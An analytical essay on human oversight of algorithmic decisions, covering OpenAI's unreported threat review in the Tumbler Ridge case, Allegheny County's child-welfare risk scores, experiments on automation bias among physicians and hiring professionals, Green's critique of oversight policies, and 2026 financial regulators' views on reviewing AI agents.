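The court fight over records has so far concerned the user's conversations. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported British Columbia's attorney general as saying that OpenAI had refused to share them with the province. On 3 December a federal judge rejected blanket secrecy and allowed only narrow redactions, although the parties may still argue over sealing the complete logs. The conversations may help outsiders judge how credible the threat looked, but they won't show what the reviewers thought of it. OpenAI's internal messages might show that, if the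 lawsuits go far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain them.

If one of the staff had written a dissent, they would first have had to explain what they disagreed with. If they believed the conversations met the referral threshold, a second investigator could have reread them and decided. If they accepted that an attack was not imminent but still thought it reckless to wait, they would have been objecting to the rule itself, and the dissent would have had to reach someone who could change the rule or make an exception. Someone who could only check whether OpenAI had applied its threshold correctly would have reached the same decision.

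The dissent would also have needed to include what the user wrote, over how many days, and why the reviewer thought it was more than fiction. It should have listed what the company could not see, such as whether the police already knew about the user. Whoever rejected the recommendation should then have signed a reply giving their reasons.

Above all, the dissent record should have listed the events that would reopen the case, including a new account belonging to the same person and any change in the referral criteria. The user did later use another account, and OpenAI appears to have begun changing its criteria before the attack. A dissent record could have given someone a reason to keep looking for a second account, though it could not have detected one by itself.

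The user's history was another possible trigger. In its motion, OpenAI defends the chatbot's behaviour by saying that it refused over 1,800 of her prompts and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times. Software can count refusals, and a large number from one user is a good reason for a person to look at the account again. The totals do not separate her two accounts, so they do not show how many refusals came after the ban.

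Someone who could order a referral and had not taken part in the original decision would also have had to read the record. By Kwon's account, the investigators and the lawyers both report to Kwon, so a dispute between them might have gone no higher than one executive. The US nuclear regulator and NASA give overruled staff formal ways to take a disagreement higher. Under OpenAI's April 2026 policy, users can appeal against a ban, but the policy describes no way for a reviewer to appeal against a decision to ban someone without referring the case to police.

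Companies have a reason to avoid such records. A memo from June 2025 warning that this user might kill people would be the plaintiffs' best exhibit, and a manager who foresaw a lawsuit might prefer to decide the matter in conversation. But a written reply to the memo could also be OpenAI's best defence if it showed that somebody took the warning seriously and had a good reason not to call the police.

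## Child-abuse risk scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to produce risk scores for families reported to its child-welfare hotline. If a family's score is high enough, an investigator visits unless a supervisor stops the visit. At OpenAI, by contrast, nothing went to the police unless somebody decided to send it. The county has given researchers its records, so outsiders know far more about how its staff treat a score than about how staff at Meta or OpenAI do.

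### What the call worker sees

State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, such as a beating or a sexual assault, whatever the score. The tool affects the other four fifths of reports, which staff may investigate or close. These mostly concern neglect, truancy or parents' drug use.

A call worker takes the report, checks the names against county databases and forms a recommendation before running the tool. The tool uses hundreds of facts about everyone in the household, including earlier reports and court and jail records, but not race. Each child gets a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees only the highest. A supervisor then reads the report and the score and makes the final decision.

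The score estimates the risk that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it more loosely as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm". The two differ because a child can suffer for years without anyone asking a judge to step in. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the county dropped that prediction because a family can be reported repeatedly without any serious abuse.

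*Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes the rules as they stood in April 2024.

| Score and ages | What the screen shows | Default action |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without a number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol", without a number | Close the report |
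| Any other combination | The number | None |

Scores in the middle of the range are advisory, while those at either end set a default decision. Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they do so regularly. Closing a high-risk report requires a supervisor's explicit approval, but investigating a low-risk one does not, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

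Under the original rules, the default for high-risk cases was a "mandatory" investigation. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that a supervisor could override this default only with reasons that were "documented and reviewed". The county's 2024 paper describes the supervisor's discretion but doesn't mention a written reason.

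Investigators and later caseworkers never see the score. A high score can lead an investigator to visit a family but can't directly influence what the investigator concludes, so the findings are a useful check on the screening decision.

The tool was still in use in 2026. According to the county's website, staff combine the score with their experience and expertise. The website does not list the thresholds, and the April 2024 paper appears to be the latest public source for them.

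### When the screen showed the wrong score

During the first year and a half that Allegheny County used its risk-scoring tool, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the calculation could omit part of a family's history. This accident produced wrong scores on a real child-abuse hotline, where it would be unethical for researchers to plant them as they can in a laboratory experiment.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score on the worker's screen. It excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 reports. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to add or remove a high-risk flag.

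The staff never saw the recalculated scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest, so they were not simply following the displayed scores. Investigators then accepted more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low for services, compared with 15% of the others. The staff had apparently noticed real problems that the displayed scores did not reflect.

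Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports with a high-risk flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake, which means they followed correct flags somewhat more than 66% of the time. Although they followed mistaken flags less often, most of these still led to an investigation. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations. Below the top band, staff treated families whose scores were too high much like those scored correctly.

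They also took the tool into account. After the launch, they investigated 71% of reports that deserved a high-risk flag, up from 58% before, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at around 45%.

This is good evidence that people can catch a scorer's errors in real work, but staff were well placed to spot these errors because they could open the family's records and see the history that the calculation had lost. They would have no such clue if a model read every record correctly and still misjudged the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned to screen reports before the tool existed, and that people hired later may not have the same habits.

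### Racial gaps with and without discretion

About 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, but half of the reports involve a Black child. Giving staff discretion could have made this imbalance worse. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of bail hearings in which judges who could depart from a risk score's recommendations produced a wider racial gap than the recommendations alone would have.

Cheng and colleagues compared Allegheny staff's decisions with what would have happened if every child scoring 15 or more, and nobody else, had been investigated. They originally found a gap in investigation rates between Black and white children of 20 percentage points using the scores alone, and 9 points under the staff's decisions. The county then told them that the identification numbers in their data sometimes mixed up different children, and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues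 (2022) used it to rerun the figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Software alone (hypothetical), 2016–18 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

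In the corrected data, relying on the software alone would have led to investigations of 59% of these children, compared with 47% under the staff's decisions, so the results are not fully comparable. But the difference remains with a stricter cut-off. The "mandatory" flag alone covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

The correction did overturn another result. The software had seemed more accurate than the staff, at 51.0% against 46.5%, but with the new data it was slightly less accurate, at 48.4% against 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either is better.

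Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors in 2021 to find out how the staff had narrowed the gap. Many thought the tool scored families with long public records too high and gave too little weight to the new allegation. One report scored 20, but the worker wanted to close it because the child was already in custody and a visit would achieve nothing. Another scored only 11, but the worker recommended an investigation because of the combination of alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and bad dental problems.

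Five of the call workers said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported. Others said they did not consider race at all, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

All this concerns a fully automatic system that the county has never used. The first two rows of the table suggest that the tool the county does use changed little for Black families compared with the years before it. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a bigger effect in a newer and larger analysis of almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, a report involving a Black child was about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced that gap by about 3 points and roughly halved the gap in removals from home within three months.

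Most of the change came in high-risk reports, which are investigated by default. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that investigations of such reports rose for both races, slightly more for white children. The default may therefore have narrowed the gap partly by leading staff to investigate white families they would previously have screened out.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also find that false alarms and missed cases became rarer for both Black and white children. Two of the three authors helped to build the tool, and the study counts errors by later removals, the outcome the tool predicts. Still, the results fit those of Cheng and colleagues. The default seems to have made the staff more consistent, and their overrides made the outcome less unequal than the score alone would have.

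### A randomised trial in Colorado

Comparing the years before and after a launch can pick up other changes made at the same time. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, avoided this problem with a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial randomised whether staff could see a household's score, and the household kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

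The Colorado tool also gave scores from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal, but no score triggered an investigation by default. Teams of about five people discussed each report and had to agree on what to do. They could ignore the score, though their notes show they looked it up at least 73% of the time.

Children in the group with visible scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. An index of six hospital measures linked to maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). Hospital records are a better test than removals because the child-welfare office doesn't create them.

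The teams did not achieve this by investigating more of the high scorers. Grimon and Mills think the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, which left more time to discuss what had recently changed. They also estimate that a rule requiring staff to investigate above a threshold score would probably have produced worse results. No group in the trial worked under such a rule, and Allegheny's default is softer because supervisors can override it. Even so, the trial is strong evidence that a score can protect children when it is only advisory.

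An advisory score may have little effect on decisions. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings in another Colorado county soon after it had introduced a similar tool. Teams there discussed each report before looking at the score. In 207 reports, only some of which had a visible score, the researchers found just two decisions that changed because of it.

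Teams questioned a score only when they disagreed with it, and then they explained what they thought the software had got wrong, such as giving old problems too much weight. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because it judged the problems to be "from the past". The transcripts don't show whether the team was right.

### How to read an override rate

Published estimates of how often Allegheny supervisors overrode the high-risk flag range from 21% of flagged children, in Cheng and colleagues' original data, to 34% of flagged reports, in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study. The studies cover different periods, and only De-Arteaga and colleagues used the scores that staff saw on the screen. Even an exact override rate would be of little use in judging how well the supervisors did their job.

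A low override rate may reflect an accurate tool or supervisors who approve everything. The same two explanations are possible for the Spanish police officers, who followed their domestic-violence tool 95% of the time. A high rate can come from good judgement or from prejudice. The table shows four imaginary offices, each with 100 flagged families. A flag is mistaken if the family needs no investigation.

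| Office | Mistaken flags | Mistaken flags overridden | Correct flags overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2% |
| B | 30 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| C | 30 | 27 | 3 | 30% |
| D | 30 | 9 | 21 | 30% |

Office A has an excellent scorer, and its supervisors correct both of the scorer's mistakes. Office B has the same override rate, but its supervisors approve flags without properly reviewing them and send investigators to 29 families who don't need them. Supervisors in office C catch 90% of the mistakes and wrongly close three reports. Supervisors in office D override 30% of the mistaken flags and 30% of the correct ones, which is no better than choosing at random, and 21 children in danger get no visit as a result.

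Office D's supervisors might be careless, or they might be closing reports about families on nicer streets. Telling which would require breaking down the overrides by race, income and neighbourhood and checking whether families with similar risks got similar treatment.

Staff know how often they override flags but not which flags were wrong, because once a supervisor closes a report, no investigator visits the family to find out. The fault in Allegheny's software created errors that researchers could identify afterwards. Staff overrode 43% of the wrong flags and 34% of all flags. That is better than office D, where the two rates would be equal, but far from office C, where they would be 90% and 30%.

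An office can look for errors without waiting for a fault. It could send investigators to a random sample of the families whose flags a supervisor had overridden, without telling the investigators about the override. This would put some families through unpleasant and unnecessary visits. The office could also follow the children through hospital records, as Grimon and Mills did. Later reports and removals are weaker evidence because they depend on somebody noticing the child again and on the county's own decisions.

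Written reasons help distinguish good overrides from bad ones. "The child is already in custody" is easy to verify and should change the decision, unlike "The mother sounds caring." But a plausible reason isn't enough, since the Colorado teams found one whenever they disagreed with a score, so an office should also compare reasons with outcomes. If children are often hospitalized after supervisors dismiss a family's record as old history, supervisors should accept that reason less readily.

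Asking for reasons only when somebody overrides the tool makes agreeing with it the easier choice. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, some call workers told researchers they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. An office could reduce this bias by also asking supervisors for a short reason in a random sample of cases where they accepted the flag.

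In 2024, the county planned to give call workers individual feedback on which of their overrides improved decisions and which made them worse. That could be very useful if the county judges the overrides by what happened to the children, but judging them only by removals could train the staff to imitate the score.

### Objections and the county's replies

The county's main defence of the tool is that staff did badly without it. They investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. But the county used the tool's own scores to judge the staff, so the comparison assumes part of what it is meant to prove. The hospital results from Colorado are better support, though they concern a different county and a tool with no default.

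Researchers held seven discussion groups with 35 participants, including parents, lawyers and social workers. According to the county's 2024 paper, participants said that risk-scoring tools extend surveillance, make child-welfare agencies more punitive and perpetuate racism, and that the money spent on them would do more good if families received it. The county replies that these concerns "did not appear justified" and that nobody had shown the participants the evidence of shrinking racial gaps.

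That evidence addresses only the complaint about racism. On surveillance, the county could point out that the overall rate of investigation has barely changed, so the tool mostly affects which families are investigated. But the tool treats a family's past dealings with public agencies as a reason for suspicion, and the participants were entitled to dislike that however many families are investigated. The complaint about money is about priorities, which no study of the tool's accuracy can settle.

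Call workers raised a related objection about poverty. Using public mental-health services creates records in the county's databases, while paying a private therapist does not. The county has said that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score, and it stopped using data on public assistance in November 2018. One supervisor told Cheng and colleagues that other records common among poorer families could have the same effect. The tool still uses data from the courts, the jail and other county systems.

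A 2023 analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents, according to the incident report *Pennsylvania County's Family Screening Tool Allegedly Exhibited Discriminatory Effects*. The county cites three studies, including an evaluation it commissioned from Stanford researchers, that found narrower racial gaps after the introduction of a tool. The ACLU and the county could both be right, since Black families can still face more investigations than white families after a gap has narrowed.

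The county's evidence on race also has limits. In *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports only "suggestive evidence" from the Stanford team that the racial gap in removals had disappeared, and its table does not mark that result as statistically significant. Other things had changed besides the tool, since the share of investigations that led to an open case fell by 20% for the reports that the tool covers and by 18.4% for abuse reports, which it does not affect. The Colorado trial found smaller gaps in harm too, but they were not statistically significant, and only about 4% of the children were Black. Rittenhouse and colleagues provide the strongest support for the county's position on race. The county does not respond on disability in its 2024 paper.

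Some critics fear that the county will eventually let the software decide alone to save money. The county says that the tool complements its staff, and the supervisors' frequent overrides support this. Yet the county could hand more decisions to the software without announcing it, by widening the ranges in which a default applies. It has already widened them for low-risk reports. An earlier rule covered only scores below 11 in families with no child under 12, and the 2024 rule covers scores up to 12 in families whose youngest child is 7.

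Mistakes are harder to detect at the low-risk end of the scale because nobody visits the family when staff wrongly accept a low-risk flag, whereas an investigator following up a mistaken high-risk flag can find that nothing is wrong. Cheng and colleagues watched a worker handle a low-risk report about a mother who was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The worker noticed that somebody had reported the same thing before, and overrode the default. The county did not report in its 2024 paper how often workers override low-risk defaults.

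## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a wrong score

Staff in Allegheny County noticed many wrong scores, but they could open the family records that were missing from the calculation. Reviewers often have no such records to check. To test how well people catch errors without them, researchers give participants software designed to make mistakes and count how many they notice.

### A heart-sound tool that gradually failed

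In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI system's recommendation for each. The researchers told the physicians that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

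Half of the physicians saw the recommendation before they listened. The other half listened first, gave an answer, and could change it after seeing the recommendation.

The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians agreed with its wrong answer 42% of the time. Over the whole session the AI was wrong on 20 of 40 recordings, yet only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

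Schlicker and colleagues had expected physicians to do better if they formed a view before seeing the recommendation. In the last block, those who did so got 52% right, slightly better than chance, while those who saw the recommendation first got 65%. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit.

Among the physicians who judged first, initial answers were about as accurate at the end of the session as at the start. They gave those answers while looking at the same mismatched pictures, so neither the pictures nor tiredness seems to explain much of the decline. People apparently abandoned correct answers because of the recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians may have blamed themselves for the disagreements, because their confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust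 in the AI. The researchers say they can't fully separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the wrong recommendations.

"Physicians" is a slightly generous description, since 18 of the 48 were medical students in their final year and only 11 were experienced doctors.

In the first block, the AI alone was right 90% of the time and the physicians who used it were right 81% of the time, so their changes lowered accuracy overall. Suppose a hospital's software is either right 90% of the time or completely broken, and its doctors perform as these physicians did. Reviewing every case would raise average accuracy only if the software were broken more than about 13% of the time. If it were broken less often, the hospital would gain more from discovering a failure quickly and switching the software off.

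### Wrong advice to radiologists

The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

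| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the mammogram study, experience helped a good deal, though even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound study, but that study could easily have missed an effect because it had few experienced doctors and drew them from many specialties.

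### Professionals who knew the software was biased

The physicians and radiologists did not know that their software was faulty, but participants in a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, had been warned. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment, which involved 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

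The applicants were real people. The researchers had recruited 528 members of the public to add up numbers against the clock and to play a game in which they received borrowed money and chose how much to return. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

One group of professionals decided without AI. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

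The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard software's advice even when it is useful, rather than automation bias.

The generic AI still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men instead. A record of this experiment would have shown reviewers constantly departing from the software, which looks like independent judgement, even though its bias still influenced their choices.

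The generic AI was unfair, but the researchers measured it as more accurate than the fair one at predicting applicants' performance (about 92% against 85%), although they did not check either figure on separate data. Most of the professionals would have earned more by following either system than they did by making their own choices. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. Such reviewers may recognise an unethical recommendation and still approve it because it suits their employer.

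The European Commission (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

### How review fails

Reviewers can miss a wrong score because of automation bias, but also because people find it hard to stay alert for rare events. If a bank's software is right 99.5% of the time and an employee checks 200 of its recommendations a day, on average one is wrong, and the employee who reads the other 199 carefully finds nothing to correct. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about "automation complacency" among staff who check software that is usually right.

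The experiments probably understate this problem. The radiologists' software was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms, and the heart-sound tool was wrong half the time. Participants also knew that researchers were watching them, and the sessions ended before they could get used to the job.

Tiredness and time pressure make reviewers more likely to miss a wrong score. According to an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the time pressure many clinicians work under is likely to compound errors from automation bias. A reviewer with two minutes per case can read the recommendation and check that nothing looks absurd, but can't look for facts the software left out.

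Sometimes reviewers have no access to the fact that would show a score is wrong. The heart-sound participants had the recording, a picture of it, and the patient's sex and age group, but they could not examine the patient or read a medical history. A reviewer who has only the software's inputs can dispute only how they were interpreted, and that takes more confidence than pointing to a fact the inputs left out.

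Reviewers also bring their own prejudices. In the hiring and lending experiment, Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones. The fair AI did not remove this bias, because the professionals could override it and some did so to choose applicants of their own nationality. An organisation that makes its scorer fair can therefore lose part of the benefit at the review stage.

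A reviewer can take the blame for a fault that only the organisation could detect. Suppose a scorer's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. A reviewer handling 50 cases a week would see one extra error a week on average, and might not recognise it. An organisation handling 5,000 cases would have 100 extra errors, enough to reveal a pattern. But the reviewer's name is on each file, so after a disaster a manager can truthfully say that a qualified person approved the decision. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share the accountability, since they can detect a malfunction more easily than a hurried doctor can.

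### Green's argument for institutional oversight

Ben Green surveys 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some prohibit decisions made solely by software, some require that staff be free to depart from it, and others require meaningful human involvement. All of them depend on people being able to oversee an algorithm, and Green argues that the evidence is against this. People struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and telling them to use their judgement doesn't give them that ability.

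Green also objects that these policies can help agencies adopt flawed software. An agency that wants to use a controversial algorithm can answer its critics by promising that a person will make the final decision, which makes the algorithm look safe without fixing its flaws. The vendor can then say that its product only gives advice, the agency can say that its staff decide, and the staff member who signed the form is held responsible for the harm. On this view, a weak reviewer can be worse than none, because without a reviewer the agency might never have won permission to use the software.

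Green proposes institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also need empirical evidence that they could do what the plan required. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

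This proposal is strong because it moves the burden of proof from critics to agencies. At present, a critic usually has to show that reviewers are failing, often without access to the records. Under Green's rule, a hospital agency would have to show that its doctors could notice when a heart-sound tool broke before buying it, and Schlicker and colleagues' results would count heavily against that claim.

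The evidence from real workplaces is more favourable to reviewers than Green's argument suggests. Allegheny's staff resisted faulty scores, and children in the Colorado trial did better when teams could see a score. Green's rule could accommodate these results, since agencies would have to produce exactly this kind of evidence. But nobody could have studied how Allegheny's staff handled faulty scores before the county started using the tool. A strict rule would therefore need an exception for limited trials, with an end date and a plan for measuring harm, or agencies could never collect the required evidence.

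Approval before adoption also does little about software that works when approved but fails a year later. Public review, like any other review, can become a formality if the reviewers lack time or expertise. Green wrote about governments, so the proposal does not cover Meta's product reviews or OpenAI's decisions about police referrals unless a legislature extends it to companies.

### What financial regulators said in 2026

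Financial regulators began to doubt human review because software may soon take more actions than people can check. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members, who include experts from finance, technology and universities, thought that keeping a "human in the loop" might become increasingly strained as firms adopt AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions by themselves. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, considered it more important to retain overall accountability.

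Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England was more explicit in her 30 June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic" and that finance might need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. For trading, she raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop activity across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. A person may still have to decide when to use it, but nobody would approve individual trades.

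The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), calls oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The hiring and lending experiment shows why incentive belongs on that list. The professionals had the authority to reject a discriminatory recommendation and knew what was wrong with it, but rejecting it could cost them money.

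The draft guidance, which is not binding, advises firms to record overrides, look for patterns in them, and investigate staff who approve everything an agent proposes. It also advises that people who did not build a system monitor it after launch.

The FSB published its final guidance in October. According to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB asks for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, with clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans".

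The FSB's call for more oversight is compatible with Breeden's doubts about it, because she rejected approval of every action and the FSB wants approval of selected ones. But if people see only the actions that set off a trigger, a badly chosen trigger can do as much damage as a careless reviewer. For example, a payment limit of £10,000 would not stop an agent from making 500 mistaken payments of £900.

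### Whether judging first helps

Reviewers are often asked to commit to a judgment before they see the score, and Allegheny's call workers do something similar. A 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by Schlicker and colleagues, found that this kind of prompt can reduce overreliance on AI, but the heart-sound study found no benefit. The results may differ because of the task, or because of how much the reviewers trusted a system advertised as 96% accurate.

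Even if judging before seeing the software's answer does not improve the final decision, it produces useful data. Suppose there are two possible answers, doctors working alone are right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the software's. A doctor and the software disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so they disagree more often as the software gets worse.

| Accuracy of the software | Disagreements per 100 cases |
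|---|---|
| 90% | 30 |
| 60% | 45 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 0% | 75 |

A doctor who sees ten patients would hardly notice a rise from three disagreements to four or five. A hospital that pooled 1,000 cases would see a rise from about 300 to 450 and could investigate without knowing any of the correct diagnoses. This works only if the audit trail keeps the doctors' first answers, because many of the disagreements will be missing from the final ones after doctors change their minds.

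### Explanations and warnings

Explanations give a reviewer reasons to check, but they can also lower accuracy when the AI is wrong. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. Among laypeople, the explanations improved diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians did not follow this pattern.

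If those figures are percentage points on the same scale, explanations would raise laypeople's average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. A company could then correctly report that explanations had made its users more accurate. But accuracy would fall only in the cases where the AI was wrong, which are the ones a reviewer is there to catch.

In other experiments, explanations did not clearly help people catch the software's errors. In the study that AuntMinnieEurope reports, clinicians using a systematically biased AI model were right 61.7% of the time, and 63.9% when it also explained its predictions, which was not a statistically significant difference. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found in their own experiment that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several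 rounds of using it. The physicians in an earlier study became much less likely to resist wrong advice when it came with a citation, which suggests that supporting material can worsen experts' judgment too.

An explanation is more likely to help if it lets the reviewer check something quickly. A reviewer who reads "The income records conflict with the declared income" can compare two documents. A fluent paragraph on why an applicant seems unreliable may only make the recommendation sound more convincing.

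Warnings have also worked poorly. The professionals who used the generic AI knew that it considered gender and nationality, yet they followed it as often as the others followed the fair one. They may have needed an instruction more than a warning. In the interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. An instruction such as "Compare the applicants with gender and nationality hidden, then look at the recommendation" would give them a procedure, which a warning such as "This system may discriminate" does not. Gaudeul and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

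### Training and planted errors

In the mammogram study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners, which offers some hope for training. But that experience takes years to gain, and a half-day course on automation bias does not replace it. Schlicker and colleagues think training that clearly specifies the reviewer's role deserves study.

Practice without feedback is unlikely to be enough for reviewers to learn to catch wrong scores. Participants in the heart-sound study saw 20 wrong recommendations in one session, but most never realised that the system had deteriorated, because nobody told them which answers were right. Participants interviewed for the hiring and lending study also said they could not judge the outcome of final decisions because they got no feedback on their own or the AI's performance.

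Planting cases with deliberately wrong scores, as airports do with fictional threats, could give reviewers feedback if they soon learned whether they had caught the errors. It should also reduce boredom by making errors more common. The experiments show that planting errors measures reviewers' performance effectively, but none tested whether it improves their work over months.

Measurement alone is valuable, provided the organisation plants enough cases. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The planted errors should include subtle ones, because reviewers could catch every obvious error, such as a score of 0.99 for a clearly harmless report, and still miss subtler mistakes. The organisation should also include correct scores that look surprising, because otherwise reviewers could score well by overriding anything unusual.

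Planting false cases is too dangerous in some settings. A false report on a child-abuse hotline could send an investigator to a real family if someone forgot to remove it. Using old cases with known outcomes in a separate exercise is safer but less realistic, because the reviewer knows it is an exercise.

### Rotation and a second reviewer

Moving people between tasks might reduce fatigue and complacency, but these experiments were too short to test it. The heart-sound participants could take a break after 20 recordings, and the initial answers in the group that judged first did not get noticeably worse over the session. This is weak evidence about how well an employee would check alerts in their third month of the work. Rotation can also make changes in the scorer harder to notice, because a reviewer who has used it for a year may sense that its recommendations have become strange, while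 a newcomer has nothing to compare them with. An organisation that rotates its staff therefore has more need to monitor the scorer centrally.

Adding a second reviewer seems the most reliable remedy in theory, but the benefit depends on how independently the two reviewers judge. In the last heart-sound block, a physician accepted a wrong recommendation 42% of the time. If two physicians judged independently, both would accept it only 17% of the time. But if the same recommendation misled both, the second might catch almost nothing that the first had missed. The second reviewer may also check less carefully because the first has already checked, or hesitate to contradict a senior colleague.

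A second reviewer would help more if they saw neither the score nor the first reviewer's verdict. It would also help if the two had different backgrounds, since two German recruiters might well share a preference for German applicants. The organisation also needs a rule for disagreements, because adding a reviewer weakens the check if a case can go ahead with either reviewer's approval.

The FSB's draft lists dual authorisation as one possible control on large transactions by AI agents. That makes sense for a £5 million payment. For the ride-hailing company, a second review of all 2,088 flagged reports would double the $104,400 bill. The company might reserve second reviews for cases where the first reviewer wants to depart from the score and, to avoid favouring agreement with the score, for a random sample of the rest.

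### From heart sounds to ethical judgement

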